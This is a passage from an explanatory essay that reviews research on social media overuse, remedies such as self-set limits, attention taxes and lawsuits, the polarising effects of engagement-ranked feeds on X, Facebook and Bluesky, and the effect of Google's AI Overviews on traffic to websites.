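The opposite reading is that people's choices show what they value. About nine in ten users wanted money to leave, and people can leave on their own, but a campus-wide shutdown is almost entirely hypothetical. Individual choice also respects differences between people. Some 40% of TikTok users did not want to give up anything for a shutdown, which would take away something many of them enjoy. The cost of weak self-control also looks small, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's $4.62 over three weeks comes to about $6 over four, far less than the $55 price of quitting.

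But choices show only what a person prefers among the available options. No student can choose a campus without TikTok, so staying on it is equally consistent with TikTok being a good product and with it being a trap. The same problem affects the estimates of $50 billion or more, at least those based on how much people would want to be paid to leave while everyone else stays.

The experiment gives good reason to think that the price of quitting overstates the benefit of social media. Respondents' two answers about TikTok differed by $79, and they would have to be very inaccurate to explain the whole gap. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the benefit is below zero. If respondents exaggerated their willingness to pay for a shutdown by $30, the average TikTok user would be slightly better off with the app, and a smaller exaggeration would be enough for the same to be true of Instagram.

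### Limits people choose, and limits they share

The best-supported remedy is to help people set their own limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in a 12-week randomised experiment. The remedy does not restrict people who do not want to change their phone use, who made up 42% of participants. Phones and apps already offer time limits, but few people use them. In the experiment, surveys walked people through the choice, and 89% of them tried the limits. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to prompt users regularly to consider limits, or to set default limits that users can change or switch off.

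The limits should also be harder to override than they usually are now. Someone who uses up their 30 minutes on Instagram will probably extend the limit if it takes only one tap. If they have to wait two minutes, the temptation may pass. The researchers randomly gave some participants delays of two, five or 20 minutes, but have yet to establish which works best. A limit with no override could lead people to abandon the tool the first time they need the app.

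Personal limits do little for someone who uses TikTok because everyone else does. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

Bursztyn and colleagues also recommend voluntary agreements to take breaks together, and some of them founded a company, Nomo, that organises such breaks. But these agreements seem likely to be fragile, because by the researchers' own estimate, the average student would still want $39 to leave TikTok if the other students left. They acknowledge in their 2024 paper that helping people coordinate may not be enough.

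A rule that applies to everyone for part of the day avoids this difficulty. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools, and some studies find that this improves pupils' well-being or results. Breaking up a large platform would not obviously help, because a student could also feel left out of several smaller networks.

### A tax on captured attention

Limits change what users do, but platforms would still earn more by holding their attention longer. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, want to change that with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a business for harm it causes to others, as a carbon tax does for emissions. They know of no country that has one for attention. Uganda introduced a social media tax in 2018, but users paid it, and it was largely meant to silence critics.

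Belgroun and colleagues regard attention as a commons, a term they take partly from Matthew Crawford. A commons is a resource that is hard to stop people from using, and each person's use leaves less for others, as with the fishing ground to which Anderson and de Palma compared attention. Belgroun and colleagues concede that people can often protect their attention by choosing to read a book instead. But they argue that notifications and similar features capture attention against a person's will, and that people need their attention to run their own lives, so the law should protect it for everyone.

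The comparison to a commons suits notifications well. If thirty apps can each interrupt someone, no single app loses much when that person stops noticing any of them. The comparison suits a feed less well, because a platform such as TikTok decides what appears there and loses business if it wears out its users. But the case for a tax requires only that platforms cause harm they do not pay for, so it does not depend on the comparison.

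In Belgroun and colleagues' model, platforms supply attention and advertisers buy it. Suppose they trade 10 million hours a day at 20 cents an hour, and each hour causes 6 cents of harm to society. A tax of 6 cents an hour makes platforms pay for that harm. Trade might then fall to 8 million hours a day, and advertisers might pay 24 cents an hour, of which platforms keep 18 after tax. Advertisers would bear 4 cents of the tax and platforms 2, but the split depends on how readily each side would give up the trade. The government would collect $480,000 a day, which it could spend on schools or mental health services.

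The 6 cents is hard to calculate. Belgroun and colleagues list many harms, including poor sleep, depression, political polarisation and loss of control over one's life, but much of the evidence is correlational. That is a serious weakness, because when researchers in the 2025 Facebook and Instagram experiment tried standard correlational methods on their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Some of the listed harms also fall on users themselves, whereas a Pigouvian tax is normally meant for harm to other people. A full calculation would also have to subtract benefits to others, such as easier access to information. Belgroun and colleagues argue that governments should act as a precaution, without waiting for certainty.

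The experiments allow a rough estimate for a tax. If 48 minutes a day of overuse costs a person $4.62 over three weeks, each hour of overuse costs about 28 cents. But a tax has to reflect the harm done by the last hour, which may differ from the average, and the tax authority cannot tell an hour of overuse from an hour somebody wanted. Harm to non-users could be much larger, judging by the $65 that students without TikTok would have given up, but those students are a poor guide to the whole population. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a small tax could help non-users but make the remaining users worse off, because they would have fewer people to interact with.

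Belgroun and colleagues therefore consider cruder measures. One, proposed earlier by Carnovale and Ramirez, would tax a platform only for the time a user spends above a threshold. With a threshold of an hour a day and a rate of 1 cent a minute, a platform would owe nothing for a user who stayed 30 minutes and 60 cents for one who stayed two hours. It would then have a reason to stop sending notifications to users approaching the hour. Belgroun and colleagues suggest a similar charge for sending more than a set number of notifications a day.

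A threshold makes the tax easier to run, but it treats an hour of lectures on YouTube like an hour of clips. A company could also split its app in two so that fewer people crossed the threshold on either, although moving between apps might give users a natural place to stop. If the tax applied only to very large platforms, a small one would pay nothing, however manipulative its design.

Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson hope that taxing digital advertising would push platforms towards subscriptions. Meta's experience in Europe, where hardly anyone paid for the ad-free versions, suggests that few people would subscribe. The experiments support the claim that platforms cause harm they do not pay for, but they do not come close to justifying a particular tax rate.

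### Regulators and juries

The EU's Digital Services Act already covers platform design. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create for society and to reduce them, if necessary by changing the design or the system that recommends content. In 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act. TikTok can contest the finding or offer changes, and if the Commission decides against it, the fine can be up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can act on a risk that a platform has failed to reduce, so it does not have to prove that TikTok harmed any particular person.

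American plaintiffs do have to prove that. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first case over social media addiction to reach trial, and thousands more are pending. The award is small for either company, but a thousand like it would total $6 billion. In June Allcott and colleagues still described the law as unsettled, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next.

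Belgroun and colleagues point out that companies whose products are accused of being addictive often appeal to individual freedom and personal responsibility. Some evidence supports this defence. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* study thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19% thought they made them worse. The standard American manual of mental disorders recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. But many of the study's participants also gladly accepted limits on their own use, which suggests they were not simply doing what they wanted.

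The experiments are less helpful to a plaintiff who says that an app caused a serious illness. Leaving Facebook reduced reported depression by only about 0.04 standard deviations, and paying people to cut back had no significant effect on it. A small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few people, but it cannot show that a particular plaintiff is one of them. All the participants were adults, so the experiments also provide no direct evidence about children, whose cases are among the most prominent.

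Free speech is another obstacle in the United States. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have to blame a platform's design rather than the posts. Platforms can reply that choosing and arranging posts is itself speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this for feeds that reflect a platform's own standards about content, but left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed that shows people whatever keeps them watching may belong to the second group.

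The legal scholar John Newman, whom Belgroun and colleagues cite, opposes a legal right to one's own attention because it would conflict with advertisers' right to speak. He prefers competition law and taxes. But a tax could also conflict with speech rights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper used by newspapers, partly because its exemptions left only a few large papers paying. An attention tax confined to the largest platforms would be open to a similar objection.

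Rules about autoplay or endless scrolling apply regardless of what the posts contain, so they should be easier to defend than rules about ranking. New York's SAFE for Kids Act goes further and bars platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. Australia has banned under-16s from having social media accounts. Young people may find it harder than adults to control their use, but they may also gain more from it, especially if they have few people like themselves nearby. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

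None of the experiments described here removed autoplay or endless scrolling, so they cannot show which features a court or regulator should object to. Allcott and colleagues suggest a useful test, in which a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance to be without it but use it anyway, and merely engaging if they would choose in advance to have it. A platform could already run this test by asking a random group of users each evening whether they want autoplay the next day.

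## Feeds ranked by engagement

A ranking system determines which posts appear in a feed. Someone who follows 300 accounts that each post five times a day could see 1,500 new posts daily but may look at only 100. Large platforms mostly start with the posts they expect to produce the most engagement.

### How a score decides what people see

A model predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, such as liking it or replying. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company chooses, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

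Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a friend's photograph of a new kitchen, and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking post B, a stranger's jibe about politics, and a 6% chance of replying to it. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.10. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, B ranks first, with 0.64 to A's 0.20. For the same user and posts, B ranks above A whenever a reply is worth more than 1.2 likes.

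A platform can also subtract points for reactions that suggest a post was unwelcome. If the user has a 0.5% chance of blocking the stranger and each block counts as −100, B's score falls from 0.64 to 0.14, and the kitchen post ranks first again.

A reply takes more effort than a like, so a company might reasonably treat it as a better sign of interest. Facebook announced in 2018 that it would give more weight to "deeper" reactions such as comments. But *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and angry reactions. Twitter appears to have gone further. In a file it published in 2023, a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets, or 150 likes, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*.

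### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its current system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers, which a separate model finds across the platform. A model based on xAI's Grok predicts how the user will react to each post, and X describes each post's final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. In May, X (2026) added a trained model to the release, along with the code to run the process from start to finish.

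Even so, it is hard to tell from the code which posts will do well. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the release less transparent than it might seem. He thinks earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, whereas the new one leaves the selection to Grok. A model can learn from users' behaviour that insults attract replies, even if the code never mentions insults.

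Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a 2026 study that compared the feeds of 715 American users with their stated values. X's ranking tended to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, especially for Democrats. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that replies, which made up less than 7% of interactions, counted for much more than likes.

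Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed about the cause. He wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", because people who replied angrily to a post then saw more like it. In July, X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost. In the example where a reply is worth ten likes, the boost would raise the score of the friend's kitchen post from 0.20 to 1.60, above the stranger's 0.64. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed an improvement.

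### What Twitter's users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking selected in February 2023 with what its users said they wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each of 806 American users, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets, mixed together in random order.

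Tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents. They made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. Readers' choice of accounts cannot fully explain the difference, because someone who follows angry people would see angry tweets in either feed.

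Participants also rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranked feed therefore held people's attention better while showing them political tweets they wanted less. Some participants may have given the answers that sounded most respectable, but a general dislike of the algorithm doesn't explain their ratings, since they liked its non-political choices.

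Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored roughly twenty tweets for each person, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own.

But hostility fell mainly because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A Democrat who enjoys jokes about Republicans but not the reverse would find this feed more pleasant, but it might also be more one-sided. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might get better results, because about half the tweets in this small pool were there only because Twitter expected them to get engagement.

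### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Milli's audit shows which tweets the ranking favoured, but not whether seeing them for days changes anyone's attitudes. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

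The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans, 1,256 of whom completed the study. Their browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. Over the next week, it moved such posts further down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

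Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. A change of about 2 degrees is small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimate is rough, since the true gain in warmth could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

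People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on their emotions. Most participants had not noticed any change to their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that promotes political posts because people react to them will therefore promote hostile ones as well.

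### Switching X's ranking on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the feed as X had designed it, whereas Piccardi's team had altered it. In summer 2023 they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the main sample had already been using the chronological feed.

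Among those people, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

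Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these opinions. A small sample cannot easily explain this, because that comparison involved about three times as many people.

The researchers also compared the first 100 posts in each feed for participants who installed an extension:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
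| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the ranking on had an effect and switching it off did not. People new to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they later returned to the chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably already followed the accounts they liked from it, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

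This explanation is plausible, but the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment. People who select a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default in ways the researchers could not measure. X has also replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the feed in 2026 may not produce the same rightward shift.

### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

The most prominent earlier experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, as part of the same project that paid people to leave those services. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the ranked feeds to chronological ones, which had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation over three months. Other teams in the project removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources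 or took out political advertisements, and found no effect on attitudes either.

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both services, but less uncivil content on Facebook. People with this feed also spent much less time on the services. These changes may have pulled attitudes in different directions, whereas Piccardi's team changed only how many hostile posts people saw.

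Critics dispute how far the results apply to Meta's normal feeds. In 2024 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The ranked comparison feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which could have hidden some of the harm that ranking does at other times. Meta's involvement also concerns some researchers, although an independent team can be misled too if a platform changes its ranking during a study without telling anyone.

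Gauthier's results suggest another reason for the null findings. Meta's experiment only switched the ranking off, for people whose friends and followed accounts already reflected years of using it. But this can explain only some of the difference, because Gauthier's team, like Guess and colleagues, found no effect on hostility between the parties in either direction. It did find effects on opinions about policy and current events, which may change more easily than feelings about a party.

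The studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one seems to do little to reduce hostility between the parties, while removing the most hostile posts reduces it slightly. It is unknown whether switching on Facebook's ranking would change new users' opinions, as it did on X.

### What a different ranking costs

Users may spend less time on a platform that ranks by something other than engagement. Milli's team could not measure this for ranking by stated preferences, because they only reordered saved tweets and nobody used the resulting feed. Meta's tests came a little closer to measuring it. Showing more posts from friends, which users had asked for in surveys, hardly changed the time people spent on Facebook, whereas Reels greatly increased the time they spent on Instagram. A company that judges a feed by time spent would see little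 reason to act on the surveys.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feeds designed to reduce hostility on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months. One promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down the feed. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts likely to interest both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

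On average across all five, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The gap between their feelings towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. A drop like Facebook's, about 22 seconds a day for every user, would certainly reduce a platform's advertising revenue noticeably, but the loss is modest compared with the one when Meta switched to chronological feeds.

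However, users rated their experience with the new feeds slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the lead researcher suggests that the team had not tested the feeds enough with users, or that news about the other party is simply "a downer". The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants probably still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones. A platform that changed everyone's feed might get larger effects, good or bad.

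Piccardi's experiment is less conclusive about whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces their use of the platform. The 2024 version found no significant change in time spent or engagement. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

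In at least one trial, people enjoyed an alternative feed more than one ranked by engagement. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 politically partisan users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, participants used an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or one that reduced the influence of toxic posts and very frequent posters. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked one. People with the engagement-ranked feed did not post, like or share significantly more than those with the other two.

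These alternatives depend on what researchers think is good for public debate, which differs from what users say they want. Stray's feeds made people slightly less hostile but also slightly less satisfied. Milli's simulated feed followed users' stated preferences and still showed them attacks on their opponents.

### Scarcity, advertising and the choice of target

Scarcity of attention does not by itself degrade public information, although critics often argue that competition for attention does. Scarcity means that a feed must leave out most posts, but it does not require the feed to favour angry ones. A chronological feed also has to leave posts out, and it favours people who post often. An account that posts 50 times a day gets ten times as many places as one that posts five times, whatever the quality of its posts.

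Advertising gives a company a reason to want more of its users' time, and therefore to rank posts by engagement. But ranking by engagement can amplify outrage even without advertising. Brady's team sold no advertisements, yet its engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports the same effect in a simulated social network, across four studies with 7,295 people. A service funded by subscriptions could have the same problem if it ranked posts by the replies they were likely to get.

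Advertising also does not force a company to give replies a particular weight. X could boost friends' posts and still sell advertisements, and Stray's feeds increased the time people spent on X. The choice of what to rank by therefore explains more of the outrage in these feeds than scarcity or advertising does, although advertising helps explain why companies choose to rank by engagement.

None of these experiments varied how much competition a platform faced. A monopoly that sold advertising would also want more of its users' time, and might rank posts the same way. The experiments support the narrower claim that ranking by engagement can make political content angrier and more partisan.

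The effect on the quality of information is less consistent. On X in 2023, the ranked feed had less than half as many posts from news organisations as the chronological one. But on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the ranked feeds had less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological ones, perhaps partly because of Meta's emergency measures. It is also unclear how much people would learn from a better feed. One of Stray's five feeds added news from 95 credible sources to make people better informed, but the trial found no significant effect on what they knew about the news.

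The experiments may also miss some of the harm, because each changed the feeds of a few thousand people without changing the incentives of everyone who posts. If a politician's staff learn that an insult reaches ten times as many people as a policy announcement, they will probably write more insults. Those insults will appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing the two kinds of feed would understate the effect of ranking.

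## Google's AI Overviews and the websites they summarise

Social media companies want people to stay in the feed, but search engines traditionally sent people to other websites. Websites let Google copy and index their pages without a signed agreement, and in return they received visitors, whom they could show advertisements or sign up as subscribers. A site could block Google's crawler, the software that collects pages for the index, but it would then mostly disappear from search results.

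An AI Overview changes this exchange by answering the question on the results page. Google's AI writes a short answer from pages in the index and shows it with links to some of them, usually above the ordinary results. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can read the answer without visiting the site that tested the cooking times. Google introduced the feature for all American users in May 2024. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that it appeared on 43% of American searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

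A summary can also help a site by linking to a page that people would not otherwise have found. Only measurement can therefore show whether websites gain or lose visitors overall.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. For two weeks, a browser extension on participants' desktop computers recorded their searches and clicks. The researchers randomly split participants into three groups. One group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

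Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so they had little reason to behave differently. The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show a summary that it then hid, which was on about 41% of searches. The researchers could therefore compare the same kinds of search with and without one. PPC Land gives the results from the latest version of the paper, revised in June 2026:

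| Searches for which Google produced a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% compared with the group that did not see them. Equivalently, hiding the summaries increased clicks by about two-thirds. The April draft had 0.38 clicks with the summaries and 0.61 without, a fall of 38%, and slightly more searches. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), the abstract for a July seminar, also gives the 39.8% figure. It reports that the summaries increased zero-click searches, those with no click on an unpaid link, by 34.5% in relative terms, or about 19 percentage points.

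When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. They also made about the same number of searches, so the summaries did not offset the lost clicks by encouraging more searches. Because most searches had no summary, clicks fell by less than 39.8% overall. In the April draft, people who saw summaries made 0.52 clicks per search across all searches, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by the others.

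The experiment found no measurable change in clicks on Google's advertisements, although websites lost visitors. People clicked on only about 0.02 advertisements per search when Google produced a summary, too few for the experiment to rule out a modest effect.

The fall in clicks came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Hiding these summaries increased clicks by 88%, while hiding ones lower down made no difference. The results just below the summary lost the most. When the summary was at the top, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. Moving a summary down might not restore a site's traffic, however, because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower when it expects people to want a link.

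After two weeks, the two groups gave almost identical ratings of their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found it. Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that such a survey could miss small gains in convenience. The average participant saw a summary about 40 times, so saving ten seconds each time would add up to less than seven minutes over two weeks, which few people would remember. The survey did detect a larger difference among people sent to AI Mode, who rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale, even though many of those who disliked it had probably already dropped out.

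People who stayed in AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, but the dropouts make this comparison unreliable.

The participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, so the results may differ on phones. But Agarwal and Sen got similar results when they swapped the groups after two weeks, and Liu reports that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

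Observational data point the same way. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Such comparisons can mislead because searches that produce summaries may differ from those that don't. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, this difference hardly mattered, since searches whose summaries were hidden got about as many clicks as searches that never had one.

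### Wikipedia and Reddit

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States before most other countries, so if the summaries replace visits, the English versions should have lost readers relative to the others. The method assumes that traffic to the different versions would have changed in parallel without AI Overviews.

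Their February draft reported a fall of about 15%, but this figure came from comparing the number of views lost instead of the percentages. English articles averaged 1,458 views a day before Google began testing the summaries in March 2024 and 1,216 afterwards, a loss of 242. The Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions lost an average of only about 21 views a day. The difference between the two losses, 221 views, is 15% of the original English average. But the other versions started with only about 153 views a day, so they lost 14% of their traffic, compared with 17% for the English versions. Proportionally, English traffic fell by less than 4% relative to the rest.

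The October revision compares proportions, counts only visits from search engines, and covers about half a million articles in each comparison. English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. A shorter comparison with Japanese still gives a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the language chosen. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect. About 5% is now the better figure.

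A 5% fall in traffic at Wikipedia is compatible with a 40% fall in visits from searches that show a summary. If 18% of searches showed one, as outside audits suggest for part of this period, and visits from those searches fell by 40%, total search traffic would fall by about 7%. The summaries also arrived later outside the United States, where many readers of English Wikipedia live.

Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities, may have gained from AI Overviews. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in ordinary search results but does not cite them in AI Overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used this difference to compare activity across 105,012 communities. After Google extended the summaries to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4% in communities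 that Google could cite, relative to the adult ones.

Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities where people mainly share opinions and experiences as in those where they mainly exchange facts. A summary can state the capital of France, but someone who wonders what living in Paris is like may want to read the whole discussion. Most of this difference disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

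However, Zhang and colleagues measured comments, and most people who visit a page never write one, so Reddit could have lost readers while gaining commenters. Adult communities are also an unusual comparison group, and anything else that helped ordinary communities after August 2024 would look like an effect of the summaries. The study gives some reason to think that discussion sites suffer less than reference sites, but it does not show that their traffic grew.

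### Google's defence

Google says that search still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day", according to MediaCat UK's *Publishers paying the price for Google’s metamorphosis*. That can be true even if search would have sent many more without the summaries. Liz Reid, a Google vice-president responsible for search, has made a more substantial argument, describing the clicks people make after seeing an overview as "higher-quality clicks", which suggests that websites mainly lose visitors who would have left at once.

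Agarwal and Sen tested whether summaries mainly remove low-value visits by recording how often visitors used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful difference between visits with and without summaries. Suppose 100 searches produce 62 visits without summaries and 37 with them, and 20 of the 62 visitors leave at once. If summaries mainly removed those brief visits, almost all of the remaining 37 visitors would stay longer. The experiment found no such pattern, so the lost visits were probably worth about as much as the others. It did not measure purchases or subscriptions, which could still differ.

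Google's better argument is competition from chatbots. Google employees have told Seufert that they had little choice, because people were coming to expect answers like ChatGPT's. Shi, Gu and Zhu found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) that people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. If AI Overviews keep some people from switching to ChatGPT, they could save websites some visits. Agarwal and Sen's experiment could not detect this effect, because the people without summaries did not know anything was missing and kept using Google.

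### What a site with 100,000 visits loses

Suppose a website received 100,000 visits a month from Google before the summaries, and half came from searches that now show one. If those 50,000 visits fall by the average 39.8%, and people search as often as before, the site loses 19,900 visits a month and keeps 80,100.

If the site instead receives 100,000 visits now, with summaries already appearing on half the relevant searches, it would have had about 125,000 without them. The 19,900 figure applies only to a site that had 100,000 visits before the summaries appeared.

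Some sites' losses also differ greatly from the average. A site that is always the first result below a summary might lose 48% of the affected visits, or about 24,000, while a shop whose customers search for it by name may lose hardly any. In the June version of their paper, Agarwal and Sen found a clear fall for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total. They found no significant effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something, although those estimates were less precise.

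Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assume that a publisher earns between $8.99 and $30.81 in advertising per thousand page views. At those rates, and with one page per visit, 19,900 lost visits would cost the site about $180 to $610 a month. The site would also lose any subscribers it might have gained from those visits.

Some publishers report much larger losses. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. But AI Overviews did not reach all American users until two-thirds of the way through that period, so they cannot have caused the whole fall. A survey in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median fall of 10% in Google traffic to large publishers over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

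Figures for zero-click searches exaggerate the effect of the summaries even more. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to another site. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of searches that would have shown a summary ended without a click even when the extension hid it. The trend is also uncertain. AdExchanger reports that the share of searches with summaries that ended without a click fell from over 45% to 38% during 2025. Users may have learned to look past the summaries, or Google may have begun showing them for questions that lead to more clicks.

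### Blocking, opting out and charging

Websites can ask AI crawlers to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a file that crawlers are supposed to obey. About 80% of leading news publishers do this, according to research by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman reported by PPC Land. Publishers that blocked the crawlers lost 23% of their traffic compared with those that had not yet done so. Some of the lost traffic presumably came from the crawlers themselves, but human visits fell too. Blocking may not have caused all of this decline, because publishers chose when to block and those already expecting trouble may have acted sooner.

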